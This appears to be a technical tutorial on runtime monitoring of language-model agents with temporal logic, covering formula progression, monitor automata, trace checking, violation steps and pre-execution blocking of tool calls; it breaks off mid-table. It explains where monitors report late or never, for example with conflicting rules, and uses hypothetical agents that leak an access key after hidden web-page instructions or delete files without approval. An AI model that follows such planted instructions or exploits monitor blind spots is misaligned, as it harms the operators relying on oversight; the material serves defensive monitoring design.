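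A simplifier that meets the condition exists but is slow. Amjad and colleagues suggest converting both the formula and its negation into Büchi automata and testing whether either automaton accepts no trace. Bacchus and Kabanza chose not to use such a simplifier. Progressing a formula without quantifiers through one step takes time proportional to its length, while deciding whether such a formula is a tautology is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all inputs. They give the example of F φ where φ is a contradiction, such as F(leak ∧ ¬leak). At every step it progresses to false ∨ F(leak ∧ ¬leak), which simplifies back to the original formula, so the program never detects that the formula cannot be satisfied. G(leak ∧ ¬leak), by contrast, becomes false at the first step.

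Their choice makes sense for planning, where an undetected dead end only lengthens the search. In a monitor, it can delay or prevent an alarm. Alamdari and colleagues accept this gap, quoting Bauer and Falcone that such cases "seldom occur in real specifications". That is plausible for formulas like F(leak ∧ ¬leak), which nobody would write on purpose, but two sensible rules can also conflict during a run.

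Suppose the company adds the rule G(leak → G ¬ans), so that the agent must stop answering customers once a secret has leaked. When the leak happens at step 7 of the example run, the request from step 5 is still open. The combined residual of the two rules is now

F ans ∧ G ¬ans ∧ G(req → F ans) ∧ G(leak → G ¬ans).

The first two conjuncts contradict each other, so no continuation can satisfy both rules. The seven steps are therefore a bad prefix for the conjunction of the two rules. A monitor that applies only the basic identities reports nothing at this point. If the agent later answers the customer, G ¬ans progresses to false and the monitor reports a violation. If the agent stays silent, the residual never changes.

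Monitoring each rule separately does not reveal the conflict. Alamdari and colleagues mention that a team with several rules can progress each formula on its own or join them all into one conjunction. Separate formulas make it easier to tell which rule the agent has broken, but in this example both separate verdicts are correctly inconclusive after step 7, and only the conjunction has a bad prefix. To find such conflicts, a team needs both the conjunction and a simplifier strong enough to detect the contradiction.

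Bacchus and Kabanza also call progression incomplete because it cannot detect when an action uses up a resource that an eventuality depends on. No simplifier can fix this, because such a trace is not a bad prefix. The same is true of a trace in which the example agent has lost its only means of reply. They suggest that the user add a safety formula forbidding the conditions that make the eventuality impossible. For the example agent, this could be a rule against disabling its own means of reply, and a monitor could detect a violation immediately.

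### From planning to language-model agents

The idea of splitting a formula into a present and a future part is older than progression. *TALplanner*, which describes a planner inspired by the work of Bacchus and Kabanza, notes that progression is similar to tableau provers for tense logics, which split a formula this way to search for a trace that satisfies it. Amjad and colleagues point out a parallel with the Brzozowski derivative of a regular expression. The derivative with respect to a letter is an expression for what may follow that letter in a matching word, much as prg(φ, s) is a formula for what may follow s.

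Bacchus and Kabanza presented a preliminary version of their planner, TLPlan, in 1995. TLPlan searches for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, so the user supplies a temporal formula to rule out pointless ones. In the blocks world, a standard test problem in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks, one such formula forbids dismantling any tower that already fits the goal. TLPlan attaches a residual to each state it visits, and when the residual becomes false, it abandons every plan that begins with the actions that led to that state. Bacchus and Kabanza report that other planners of the time seemed to reach their limit at 11 or 12 blocks, and that fairly simple formulas could sometimes reduce planning time from exponential to polynomial.

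A planner progresses a formula along many imagined traces, whereas a monitor does so along one real trace. Havelund and Roşu (2001) used progression for monitoring in *Monitoring Programs using Rewriting*, presenting "formula transforming" as a new and efficient way to test programs against LTL formulas. Their tool, Java PathExplorer, was developed at NASA's Ames Research Center. It inserts instructions into a compiled Java program so that the program emits events as it runs. A separate observer, which may run on another computer, receives the events and rewrites the formula after each one. The rewriting is done in Maude, a language designed for this purpose, and the progression rules are almost the entire program.

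Roşu and Havelund's *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification* describes an application to K9, an experimental NASA rover whose 35,000-line C++ controller carries out plans made up of actions and sub-actions. A testing tool automatically generated plans, along with formulas that a correct execution of each plan had to satisfy, and checked the controller's behaviour against them. One formula was G(start(a) → F succeed(a)), which means that whenever action a starts, it eventually succeeds. It has the same form as G(req → F ans), so no finite trace can settle it under LTL₃. Roşu and Havelund could still get a result at the end of a test because they evaluated a finished trace as if its last state repeated forever.

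Bauer and Falcone connected progression to LTL₃ and credited the technique to planning. They wanted to monitor systems with no central observer, such as a car that should warn its passengers if one of them is not wearing a seat belt above a certain speed. The sensors belong to different components, and sending every reading to one place would overload a network that the brakes may also depend on. In their design, each component has its own monitor with its own residual. When the most urgent part of a residual concerns a proposition that the component cannot observe, its monitor sends the formula to a component that can. The message takes one step to arrive, so the formula marks that proposition with an extra operator meaning "at the previous step". The receiving monitor must look up what it observed at that step, so these monitors, unlike the loop above, store some past observations as well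 as a residual.

Alamdari and colleagues applied the method to language-model agents in an algorithm called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), which makes two main additions to the loop above. First, the labelling function can itself be a language model that decides which propositions hold at a step, though the soundness theorem assumes that it makes no mistakes. Second, TRAC keeps a witness, a list of the steps at which the residual changed, with the input, output, propositions and new residual for each. In the example run, the witness for G(req → F ans) would contain steps 1, 4 and 5. The witness for G ¬leak would contain only step 7, so a person checking why the monitor raised an alarm would have to read one step instead of eight. Because residuals are readable formulas, Alamdari and colleagues also use them to write reminders into the agent's prompt when a violation seems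 likely.

A variant of TRAC restarts from the original formula after every conclusive verdict so that it can detect repeated violations. This suits G ¬leak, where each further leak would produce a new report, but it changes the rule expressed by ¬del U ok. The approval at step 3 satisfies the formula, the monitor returns to ¬del U ok, and the deletion at step 4 then counts as a violation even though the supervisor approved it one step earlier. Because the residual is ¬del U ok before every step, the monitor reports a violation whenever a deletion occurs without an approval at the same step, which makes it a monitor for G(del → ok). Restarting only after violations would avoid this, since the approval at step 3 would then leave the residual at true.

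## How large can the residual formula grow, and when is an automaton better?

Each progression rule produces true, false, a subformula of its input, or a combination of such results with ¬, ∧ and ∨. Every residual is therefore a Boolean combination of subformulas of the original formula.

This limits how many different residuals there can be. If the original formula has n subformulas, each either true or false on the rest of the trace, there are at most 2^n cases. The meaning of a Boolean combination depends only on which of these cases make it true, so at most 2^(2^n) combinations differ in meaning, however long the run. Most formulas stay far below this limit. For example, the response property R = G(req → F ans) has five subformulas (req, ans, F ans, req → F ans and R itself), so its limit is 2^32, or about four billion. With a good simplifier, only two residuals occur, R and F ans ∧ R.

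The written formula can still grow without limit if the simplifier only removes true and false. For instance, a million unanswered requests leave a million copies of F ans. Bauer and Falcone consider this growth a disadvantage of progression compared with automata, but add that a few practical simplification rules usually prevent it.

### How much memory the worst case needs

Roşu and Havelund proved an upper and a lower bound on the memory that a monitor needs for a formula of size m. For the upper bound, they write each residual as an exclusive or of conjunctions of subformulas. There are at most m subformulas, so there are at most 2^m different conjunctions. The monitor can store one bit for each conjunction to record whether it occurs, so the residual fits in O(2^m) space. They warn that this bound assumes an ideal rewriting engine, and that they do not know whether Maude achieves it.

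The lower bound on memory is Ω(2^(c√m)) bits for some constant c, and it applies to every monitor that reads the trace forwards. The proof uses traces made up of a list of k-bit codes, an end marker and one more code. The rule is that the last code must also appear in the list. When the marker arrives, the monitor must have stored which of the 2^k possible codes were in the list, since any of them could come next. There are 2^(2^k) possible sets of codes, so the monitor needs at least 2^k bits. An LTL formula of length proportional to k² can express this rule, so k is proportional to √m. The proof uses Roşu and Havelund's semantics for finished traces.

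Nobody is likely to give an agent a rule like this. In Roşu and Havelund's experiments, the formula rarely grew to more than twice its original size.

### Keeping the formula short

A canonical form gives all formulas that are equivalent in propositional logic the same written form, apart from the order of their parts. Roşu and Havelund's form uses exclusive or, written ⊕, which is true when exactly one of its two sides is true. It replaces ¬α with true ⊕ α, and α ∨ β with (α ∧ β) ⊕ α ⊕ β. The simplifier then multiplies out the conjunctions and applies α ∧ α = α and α ⊕ α = false. The million copies of F ans collapse into one, and ok ∨ ¬ok becomes true:

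```
ok ∨ ¬ok
  = (ok ∧ (true ⊕ ok)) ⊕ ok ⊕ (true ⊕ ok)
  = (ok ⊕ ok) ⊕ ok ⊕ true ⊕ ok
  = true
```

The canonical form treats each temporal subformula as an indivisible unit, so the contradiction X X ok ∧ X X ¬ok does not reduce to false until two more steps have passed. It can also lengthen a formula, as when a disjunction of ten different subformulas becomes an exclusive or of 1,023 conjunctions.

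Sharing also saves memory, because the program stores each distinct subformula once and refers to that copy wherever the subformula occurs. The program can cache the results of progression too, so it never rewrites the same residual with the same set of propositions twice. Roşu and Havelund tested caching on a trace of 100 million events, made by repeating a short sequence of traffic lights. Caching cut the monitoring time from about 1,500 seconds to 185, a rate of about 540,000 events per second.

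Neither technique removes a conjunct that another conjunct implies, which matters for deadlines. Let D be G(req → F≤3 ans), and suppose a request arrives at every step and no answer ever comes.

| Step | Propositions that hold | Residual with all conjuncts | Residual without implied conjuncts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {req} | F≤2 ans ∧ D | F≤2 ans ∧ D |
| 2 | {req} | F≤1 ans ∧ F≤2 ans ∧ D | F≤1 ans ∧ D |
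| 3 | {req} | F≤0 ans ∧ F≤1 ans ∧ F≤2 ans ∧ D | F≤0 ans ∧ D |
| 4 | {req} | false | false |

An answer within one step is also an answer within two, so the tightest deadline implies all the others. A simplifier that applies this rule keeps only the tightest deadline. Without this rule, the residual records exactly which recent requests are still open. For a deadline of k steps, there are then 2^k possible residuals besides false, compared with k + 1 with the rule. For k = 20, that is 1,048,576 compared with 21.

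The difference matters for caching, because each new residual needs its own cache entries. For this reason, Roşu and Havelund warn that caching may work less well for logics with time limits. Thati and Rosu (2005) give bounds for monitoring metric temporal logic, whose operators carry numerical time limits. These bounds are exponential in the length of the formula plus the sum of all its numerical constants, so changing a deadline from 3 to 300 raises them sharply. Testing for implied conjuncts in general would be as hard as recognising tautologies, but a few special rules, like the one for deadlines, take little computation.

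### Building the automaton

Since a formula has only finitely many inequivalent residuals, a program can compute all the monitor's possible states before the run starts. Bauer and colleagues do this with Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton may have several possible moves on the same input. It accepts an infinite trace if some sequence of moves passes through accepting states infinitely often. Here is the construction for ¬del U ok.

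1. Build one automaton, A, for the formula and another, B, for its negation. A starts in a state called "waiting" and stays there while neither ok nor del holds. It moves to "approved" when ok holds, and from there it accepts everything. If del holds without ok, it has no move. B also starts in "waiting" and stays there while neither holds, but it moves to "breached" if del holds without ok, and has no move if ok holds. Both of B's states are accepting, because a trace on which approval never comes also violates the formula.
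2. For each state, check whether the automaton accepts any infinite trace from there, and delete the state if it does not. This emptiness check takes time proportional to the size of the automaton. In the example, all four states pass.
3. Run both automata on the finite trace so far. If A can still be in some state, at least one continuation satisfies the formula, so the trace is not a bad prefix. If B can still be in some state, at least one continuation violates the formula, so the trace is not a good prefix.
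4. Make both automata deterministic. The new states are sets of old states, and each set contains all the states that the old automaton could be in. The empty set means that no state is left.
5. Combine the two into one machine with three outputs. The output is "violated" if A has no state left, "satisfied" if B has none left, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Finally, merge any states that behave identically.

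The result for ¬del U ok has three states.

| State | Verdict | Next state if neither holds | Next state if ok holds | Next state if del holds without ok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | inconclusive | waiting | approved | breached |
| approved | satisfied | approved | approved | approved |
| breached | violated | breached | breached | breached |

During the run, the monitor looks up one table entry per step, so the work per step does not depend on the formula's complexity or how long the run has lasted. The software package *LTL3 Tools* generates such automata from formulas.

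The main computation, building the automata, happens before the run. Translating the formula into Büchi automata can increase the size exponentially, and making them deterministic can do so again, so a formula of length n can lead to 2^(2^O(n)) states. Bauer and colleagues cite a result by Kupferman and Vardi that a doubly exponential number of states is sometimes unavoidable. Bauer and colleagues avoid the second increase by leaving the automata nondeterministic and, during the run, tracking the set of states each could be in. The work per step then depends on the size of those sets.

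In practice, the automata are usually small. For almost all the LTL formulas in the specification collection that Bauer and colleagues examined, the monitor had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

The same construction works for other logics that have Büchi automata. Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, applies it to a logic in which the order of independent actions does not affect the verdict. This logic could suit an agent that makes several tool calls in parallel, but the worst-case size is much larger, and no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds it.

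### What each method offers an operator

The automaton's main advantage is that it reports every good and bad prefix at the earliest possible step. It relies on an emptiness check done before the run, while progression would need a complete simplifier after every step to achieve the same result. For the two rules that conflict about answering customers after a leak, an automaton for their conjunction reports the violation at step 7, but progression with only the basic identities may never report it.

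Speed is a weaker argument for the automaton. At 540,000 events per second, rewriting takes about two microseconds per step, while a language model often takes seconds to choose an action. That figure comes from one short formula, but rewriting could be much slower on longer formulas and still keep up with the agent.

Checking fewer propositions matters more, especially if checking them means calling another language model. Roşu and Havelund's automata use decision trees that check propositions only as needed. In the "waiting" state above, the monitor can check ok first and skip del if ok holds, and after approval it doesn't need to check anything. Progression can also skip propositions that cannot affect the current residual.

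The advantage of progression is that its state is a formula that people can read, whereas "state 17" means nothing without a key.

With progression, the operator can also easily add a rule during a run by joining the new formula to the current residual with ∧. The rule then applies only from the next step onwards. If the company added ¬del U ok just after step 3 of the example run, the monitor would report the deletion at step 4 as a violation, because the approval came before the rule. To account for earlier steps, the operator would first have to progress the new formula through the stored trace. With automata, the operator can start a new machine alongside the old ones, but needs a new machine for the whole conjunction to find conflicts between the rules.

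For short rules, a team can have both readable states and early detection. Roşu and Havelund build an automaton by progressing the formula through every possible set of propositions until no new residuals appear, using a validity checker to merge equivalent ones. Each state corresponds to a residual, which the team can keep as the state's label. Roşu and Havelund's program took about 0.2 seconds for a traffic-light rule and 13.2 seconds for the artificial formula ((a U b) U c) U d, whose automaton has seven states besides true and false. When rules are long or change often, progression without a precomputed table makes more sense.

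### Checking the trace directly

In *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026) avoid both residuals and automata for some formulas by keeping the trace and evaluating the formula on it directly. Their method uses Kupferman and Vardi's notion of an informative trace, which contains enough information to establish the formula without any assumptions about later steps. Establishing X φ requires a next step in the trace at which φ holds, and establishing φ U ψ requires a step at which ψ holds. No finite trace can establish G φ, since a later step could violate it.

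The monitor reports "satisfied" once the trace is informative for a guarantee formula, and "violated" once it is informative for the negation of a safety formula. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. For the safety formula G ¬leak, the monitor evaluates the negation, F leak, which becomes true at step 7, so it reports "violated" at that step.

One check takes time proportional to the length of the trace times the length of the formula. Roşu and Havelund describe a similar check for their own semantics. The program starts at the last step and works backwards, because the value of a subformula at one step depends only on that step and the next. It needs only two bits per subformula besides the stored trace.

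Brunello and colleagues proved that their method gives the correct verdict for all "intentionally safe" and "intentionally cosafe" formulas. A safety formula is intentionally safe if every bad prefix is informative for its negation. A guarantee formula is intentionally cosafe if every good prefix is informative for the formula itself. G ¬leak and G(req → F≤3 ans) are intentionally safe, and F done and ¬del U ok are intentionally cosafe. The method does not cover G(req → F ans) because it is neither a safety nor a guarantee property.

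The guarantee formula F(done ∧ (X ok ∨ X ¬ok)), adapted from their example, fails the test. The trace {done} is a good prefix because ok must be either true or false at the next step, but the check remains inconclusive until that step arrives. Progression with the canonical form gives the verdict immediately because the residual contains ok ∨ ¬ok. Bauer and colleagues argue against basing monitors on informative prefixes because of such delays.

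The method also checks each formula for only one kind of conclusive verdict. For ¬del U ok, it reports an approval that comes in time but not a deletion without approval, which is the event an operator most wants to know about. Checking the negation as well would catch the deletion in this case.

Brunello and colleagues also study formulas of the form G ψ and F ψ, where ψ refers only to the present and past. The rule that every deletion must have an approval at the same step or earlier has this form, and every safety or guarantee property that LTL can express can be written in it. The method covers all these formulas on finite traces, but on infinite traces there are exceptions, such as the formula stating that at some step, ok held at the previous step. The trace {ok} is a good prefix for this formula, even though the step that would make it true has not happened yet. Brunello and colleagues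 give an algorithm that detects such exceptions in polynomial memory, whereas the known method for LTL in general needs exponential memory.

Their paper is theoretical and contains no timings, but it refers to their separate study of early failure detection, in which trace checking substantially improved performance.

The method suits an auditor who checks a finished log once. An online monitor that repeats the whole check after every step does much more work. Over a run of 1,000 steps, it evaluates the formula at about 500,000 positions, though this may still be practical for a short rule.

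A monitor can check formulas about the past more efficiently because, as Roşu and Havelund note, a program can evaluate them forwards. For the deletion rule, the monitor needs only one bit, which records whether an approval has occurred. However, some safety formulas in ordinary LTL become far longer in any translation to this form, because they need an automaton of doubly exponential size, while a formula about the past needs one of at most exponential size.

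## At which step did the violation happen?

When a monitor raises an alarm, the operator usually wants to know which step broke the rule. The violation step of a trace is the last step of its shortest bad prefix, which Kupferman and Vardi call a minimal bad prefix.

A trace cannot have two violation steps. It has exactly one prefix of each length, so if any of them are bad, exactly one is the shortest. Let n be its length. Later steps cannot undo the violation, because every continuation of a longer prefix σ₁…σₘ is also a continuation of σ₁…σₙ:

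σ₁…σₘw = σ₁…σₙ(σₙ₊₁…σₘw).

The violation happens at step n if no continuation of σ₁…σₙ satisfies the rule but some continuation of σ₁…σₙ₋₁ does. No continuation of a longer prefix σ₁…σₘ satisfies the rule either, because it is also a continuation of σ₁…σₙ. For a monitor based on progression, n is the step at which the residual becomes a contradiction.

The example run violates G ¬leak at step 7. After step 6, the run could still have satisfied the property if the agent had leaked nothing from then on. After step 7, the agent can take the post down and the company can replace the key, but the trace will still contain a leak.

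Some traces violate a rule without any single step causing the violation. For example, ¬del U ok can be false only because approval never comes. A rule that contradicts itself also has no violation step, because the empty trace is already a bad prefix for it and the rule is violated before the run begins.

### The violation, the report and the cause

A violation can occur at a different step from the one where the monitor reports it, and both can differ from the step that caused the violation.

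Under the rule G(req → F≤3 ans), the step at which a violation occurs doesn't necessarily identify its cause. The customer's second request comes at step 5, so the agent must answer by step 8. It doesn't, so the violation occurs at step 8, where the agent only reads a web page, which is harmless in itself. The agent could also have answered at step 5, 6 or 7, so the failure can't be attributed to any single step.

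Alamdari and colleagues use a similar rule in TextWorld, a text-based game in which the agent cooks a meal. The agent may take the knife only if it will chop, slice or dice something within the next four steps. As the rule is worded, the agent's mistake is taking the knife, but the rule also requires an auditor to report the violation at the fourth step afterwards, no earlier. This agrees with the definition, since the agent could still have used the knife until then.

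The cause can also be something the rule does not mention. Suppose the web page at step 6 of the example run contained hidden text telling the agent to post the access key. The violation step for G ¬leak is still step 7, but an engineer who wants to prevent the next leak has to look at step 6.

### How a monitor can report late, or never

Suppose the company requires the agent to report every leak to the security team, G(leak → F report). The legal department then forbids the agent to report anything once a leak has happened, G(leak → G ¬report). No trace with a leak satisfies both rules, so their conjunction is equivalent to G ¬leak. The violation step for the conjunction is therefore step 7, where the leak happens.

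Two separate monitors do not detect this conflict, just as they did not detect the earlier one over answering customers. G(leak → F report) is a response property, so it has no bad prefixes. G(leak → G ¬report) has bad prefixes, but each of them contains a report. If the agent never reports the leak, neither monitor ever announces a violation. If the agent reports it at step 9, the monitor for the legal department's rule announces a violation at that step, two steps after breaking one of the two rules became unavoidable.

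Joining the rules into one formula is not enough if the monitor simplifies only by propositional logic. After step 7, the residual contains

F report ∧ G ¬report.

Such a simplifier treats F report and G ¬report as two unrelated units. It would find this contradiction if it first rewrote G ¬report as ¬F report. But if the legal department had also forbidden answers, the same rewriting would give F report ∧ ¬F(report ∨ ans), and the simplifier would miss the contradiction because F report and F(report ∨ ans) are different units.

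The delay depends on how the rules are written, even when their meaning stays the same. The table pairs the legal department's rule with four versions of the security team's rule. The conjunction of each pair is equivalent to G ¬leak, so the violation always happens at step 7. The middle column shows the step at which a monitor first reports a violation if it progresses the conjunction with only the basic identities and no proposition holds after step 8. The last column uses a classification by Kupferman and Vardi.

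| Security team's rule | First report | Class of the conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| G(leak → report) | step 7 | intentionally safe |
| G(leak → X report) | step 8 | accidentally safe |
| G(leak → F≤3 report) | step 10 | accidentally safe |
| G(leak → F report) | never | pathologically safe |

The classes rest on informative prefixes, which trace checking also uses. Kupferman and Vardi define them through a set of obligations for each step. To decide whether a prefix of n steps is informative, take the negation of the rule and move every ¬ inwards until it applies only to propositions. The prefix is informative if there are sets O(1), …, O(n + 1) such that:

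- O(1) contains the negated rule;
- each obligation in O(i) either holds at step i or leaves its remainder in O(i + 1), as the expansion laws prescribe;
- O(n + 1) is empty.

For G ¬leak, the negated rule is F leak. The sets O(1) to O(6) contain only F leak, O(7) contains F leak and leak, and O(8) is empty because the leak at step 7 meets both obligations. The first seven steps are therefore an informative bad prefix.

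For the pair in the last row of the table, the negated rule is

F(leak ∧ G ¬report) ∨ F(leak ∧ F report).

The left half leads to the obligation G ¬report, which carries over from each set to the next, so the sets never become empty. The right half requires a report. If no report comes, no prefix is informative.

A safety formula is intentionally safe if all its bad prefixes are informative. It is accidentally safe if some bad prefixes are not informative, but every trace that violates the formula eventually has one that is. It is pathologically safe if at least one violating trace has no informative bad prefix. A monitor that uses only the basic identities reports a violation no later than when the prefix becomes informative, since by then every relevant part of the formula has turned into true or false. The report may come late if the formula is accidentally safe, and may never come if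 it is pathologically safe.

Kupferman and Vardi's example of the pathological class is [G(q ∨ F G p) ∧ G(r ∨ F G ¬p)] ∨ G q ∨ G r. It is equivalent to the simpler G q ∨ G r, because once q and r have each failed at some step, the formula requires p to be true forever from some point on and also false forever from some point on, which is impossible. Kupferman and Vardi do not expect such formulas to be common, because an author could remove the redundancy. That is plausible when a formula has a single author. But the two reporting rules are each as simple as they could be, and their conjunction is still pathologically safe, so a company whose departments write rules independently may encounter the problem more often.

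A simple syntactic restriction keeps a formula out of the pathological class. Kupferman and Vardi prove that a formula is intentionally or accidentally safe if ¬ applies only to propositions and the only temporal operators are next and release (which can express both G and weak until). A deadline meets this condition because F≤k abbreviates a combination of X and ∨. A team that puts a deadline on every eventuality can therefore be sure of detecting any violation, though perhaps some steps late.

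Late detection matters more for a running agent than in model checking. For intentionally and accidentally safe formulas, Kupferman and Vardi avoid the doubly exponential automaton by constructing a nondeterministic one of only exponential size, which recognises at least one bad prefix of every violating trace. They argue that in practice it offers almost all the same benefits. But they are writing about model checking, which searches a model of the system for errors, so a slightly longer error trace does little harm. When an agent is running, the extra steps really happen, and one of them may be another leak.

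### Testing for contradictions

A monitor can report every violation at its violation step by testing after each step whether any trace satisfies the residual. This problem is PSPACE-complete, like recognising tautologies, and Amjad and colleagues let the monitor's builder choose between a complete test and one that needs less computation but misses some contradictions.

For an agent with a few short rules, the complete test may well be practical. The monitor needs to repeat it only when the residual changes, which for the two reporting rules without a deadline happens once in the eight steps, at the leak. The monitor can also limit the test to the open obligations, here F report ∧ G ¬report. A contradiction among these is always a genuine violation, because no trace can satisfy all the conjuncts of the residual if none can satisfy these together. However, this smaller test may miss a conflict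 that also involves the original rules.

It would be better to find such conflicts before the run. Checking that the two reporting rules are jointly satisfiable doesn't reveal the conflict, because any trace without a leak satisfies both. The team has to check whether the rules remain satisfiable together with F leak, and do the same for every other event that triggers a rule. It can also test whether the conjunction of the rules is pathologically safe. That problem is also PSPACE-complete, but the team has to solve it only once. ContrAgent, a monitor for tool-using agents by Xiao and colleagues, includes a conflict analysis of the whole rule library. It relies on this analysis to catch conflicts because it checks each rule separately during a run.

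### What evidence a monitor can attach

A verdict of "violated" alone doesn't help an engineer much. Francalanza and Cini (2020) point out in *Computer Says No* that adding the trace helps little. The engineer still has to find out which half of a conjunction failed, or at which repetition an "always" rule failed. The monitor must already have determined this to reach its verdict.

TRAC attaches a witness, which lists the steps at which the residual changed. For G ¬leak, this narrows the search to a single step. For G(req → F≤3 ans), the witness contains all eight steps, because the countdown changes the residual at every step while a request is open. Only the last four are relevant, and the reader has to find them by looking for the last step at which no request was open.

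Francalanza and Cini's monitor attaches a proof. They give two sets of rules, one for proving that a finite trace is enough to satisfy a formula and one for proving that it is enough to violate it. Take the variant of the example run in which the agent deletes the file before the supervisor approves. The trace begins {req}, {}, {del, ans}, and the proof that it violates ¬del U ok works back from the deletion:

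1. At step 3, ok is false and ¬del is false, so the trace from step 3 onwards violates ¬del U ok.
2. At step 2, ok is false, and the trace from step 3 onwards violates the formula, so the trace from step 2 onwards does too.
3. The same reasoning applies at step 1, so the whole trace violates the formula.

The monitor builds such proofs as the run proceeds, keeping an unfinished proof only while later steps could complete it. Francalanza and Cini show that the search always terminates and that the monitor never changes a conclusive verdict. Termination matters if the agent has to wait for the monitor before its next step.

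Requiring proofs delays some verdicts. For instance, every infinite trace satisfies X true, but the proof rules cannot establish this until one step has occurred. Francalanza and Cini prove that their system is sound and, by examples like this one, that it is incomplete. Because the system can use only what has happened at particular steps, it cannot prove a violation of the two reporting rules unless a report comes. Those rules fail at step 7 because no possible future satisfies both F report and G ¬report. A monitor that finds this with a satisfiability test could attach the two conflicting obligations as its evidence.

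### Why the evidence does not settle blame

A witness or a proof explains why the formula is false of the trace, assuming the labels are right, but not why the agent acted as it did. Even if the web page read at step 6 caused the leak, TRAC's witness for G ¬leak omits that step, because reading the page left the residual unchanged. A proof would include step 6, but only as a step at which nothing leaked. No proposition in the example records what a page contains.

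Whether the agent is at fault for missing the deadline depends on whether it could have answered the request in time. If the company's mail server was down from step 5 to step 8, the violation step and the proof are the same as if the agent had ignored the customer.

Xiao and colleagues build part of this distinction into the rules. Each of their contracts has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service always supplies valid authorisation data, and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The contract fails if the trace permanently violates the guarantee and has not permanently violated the assumption. If the trace permanently violates the assumption, the contract becomes idle, and the agent does not count as having broken it.

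This helps with the mail server, but the definition ignores order. Suppose the agent issued an excessive refund at step 3 and the policy service first failed at step 9. Evaluated over the whole log, the assumption is false, so the contract is idle and the refund does not count against the agent. This is logically consistent, because the contract means "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee". After step 3, a failure of the assumption can still make that statement true, so the first three steps are not a bad prefix for it. But the definition is a doubtful way to assign blame, since the later failure had nothing to do with the refund.

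### Continuing after a violation

LTL₃ requires the monitor to latch, which means keeping a conclusive verdict for the rest of the run. This is the right behaviour for checking whether the agent ever broke the rule, but the monitor would not report a second leak at step 9.

The variant of TRAC that resets after each conclusive verdict would report the second leak. Alamdari and colleagues also intend it to recover from false alarms caused by wrong labels. Each reset empties the witness, so each report covers only the steps since the previous reset. For G ¬leak, the number of reports equals the number of steps at which something leaked. If the proposition instead described a lasting condition, such as "the database is open to the public", the count would go up at every step until somebody closed the database.

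Resetting the monitor after a violation can undercount violations of rules with deadlines. Suppose another request had arrived at step 7 of the example run and no answers ever came. The request from step 5 would miss its deadline at step 8, and the one from step 7 would miss its deadline at step 10. Resetting after step 8 discards the open obligation from step 7, so the monitor reports one violation instead of two.

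A monitor could avoid this by deleting only the conjunct that became false and keeping the others. It would then have to give up one of the simplifications that keep residuals short. After step 7, the residual is

F≤0 ans ∧ F≤2 ans ∧ G(req → F≤3 ans).

A simplifier that keeps only the tightest deadline removes F≤2 ans. The monitor can still find the first violation, but it no longer has a record of the later request.

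### Checking a step before it happens

For a leaked key or a deleted file, an alarm at the violation step is already too late. A monitor placed between the agent and its tools can do the check in advance:

1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. The labelling function determines the set s of propositions that would hold if the call went ahead.
3. The monitor computes prg(residual, s) but does not store it yet.
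4. If the result is a contradiction, the monitor blocks the call and keeps the old residual. Otherwise, the call goes ahead and the monitor stores the new residual.

At step 7 of the example run, the agent proposes to post the access key. With s = {leak}, G ¬leak progresses to false, so the monitor blocks the call and the trace never contains a leak. The monitor keeps the old residual because, if it stored false, it would have to block every later call as well.

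ContrAgent blocks a call at the first prefix that permanently violates a contract. Xiao and colleagues compare it with other systems that check calls before they run, such as FORGE, whose policies are written in Datalog, a query language without temporal operators. Such a policy can make an action depend on an earlier approval but cannot require a follow-up action.

Detection delay has more serious consequences for this kind of monitor. Suppose the company has only the two reporting rules. Posting the key makes it impossible to satisfy both, but a monitor without a satisfiability test does not detect the conflict and allows the call. With the test, it would have prevented the leak.

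ContrAgent can check the name and arguments of a tool call before the tool runs, but it can evaluate propositions about the result only after the tool returns it. If a rule forbids database queries that return passwords, and the query itself looks ordinary, the monitor detects the violation only after the database has returned the passwords.

Blocking also works poorly against omissions. Before step 8 of the example run, the residual of G(req → F≤3 ans) contains F≤0 ans, so any call that does not answer the customer would violate the rule. A monitor that blocks all such calls permits the agent only to answer, which would satisfy the rule. But if the agent cannot answer because the mail server is down, it can do nothing. Blocked calls do not count as steps, so the trace never reaches the deadline, and the rule remains formally unbroken while the customer waits. A prefix that is not bad has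 some continuation that satisfies the rule, but the agent may be unable to produce one.

Intervening earlier leaves more steps in which to prevent a violation. Alamdari and colleagues estimate the risk of a violation by sampling several possible continuations from the agent's model, progressing the formula along each one and counting how many violate it. In their experiments, the samples extend three steps ahead. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the monitor can choose the sampled output with the fewest predicted violations, add the residual to the agent's prompt in plain language, or take the next action from a model whose only instruction is to obey the rules. At step 6 of the example run, a reminder that a customer is still waiting could prompt the agent to answer in time. The agent might also have answered without the reminder, since it has not yet broken the rule at that step.

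## Why can an unmet eventuality be declared only at a horizon?

The example run goes eight steps without completing its task, but none of them is a violation step for F done. A violation step leaves no continuation that satisfies the formula. F done can still be satisfied after any finite trace, even one in which the agent has repeated the same failed search a million times, because done could hold at the next step.

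After step 8, a monitor can report that done has not occurred by step 8, and no later step can change that. But F done is false only if F≤k done is false for every bound k. Eight steps without done make F≤k done false for k from 0 to 7 and leave it open for every larger k. Each further step without done rules out one more bound, but infinitely many remain. Ruling them all out requires knowledge of the entire future, such as proof that the run will repeat a loop forever.

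The horizon is the step at which observation stops, because the run ended or its budget ran out. An eventuality still open at that step is unmet at the horizon. If the agent has a budget of eight steps, treating an unmet F done as a failure in effect enforces F≤7 done. For G(req → F ans), the implied deadline varies by request. With a horizon of 8, the request at step 5 has three more steps to get an answer, while a request at step 8 would have none.

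### What a written deadline changes

A deadline in the formula applies equally to every request. The bounded operator has a recursive definition:

- F≤0 p = p
- F≤k p = p ∨ X F≤k−1 p, for k ≥ 1

Its progression rules follow directly:

- prg(F≤0 p, s) = prg(p, s)
- prg(F≤k p, s) = prg(p, s) ∨ F≤k−1 p, for k ≥ 1

When p fails, the rule for F keeps the same formula, so the formula can stay unresolved forever. The rule for F≤k lowers the bound by one each time p fails, and at 0 the result is true or false. The next table compares the two versions of the response rule on the example run, where R is G(req → F ans) and D is G(req → F≤3 ans).

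| Step | Propositions that hold | Residual of R | Residual of D |
|---|---|---|---|
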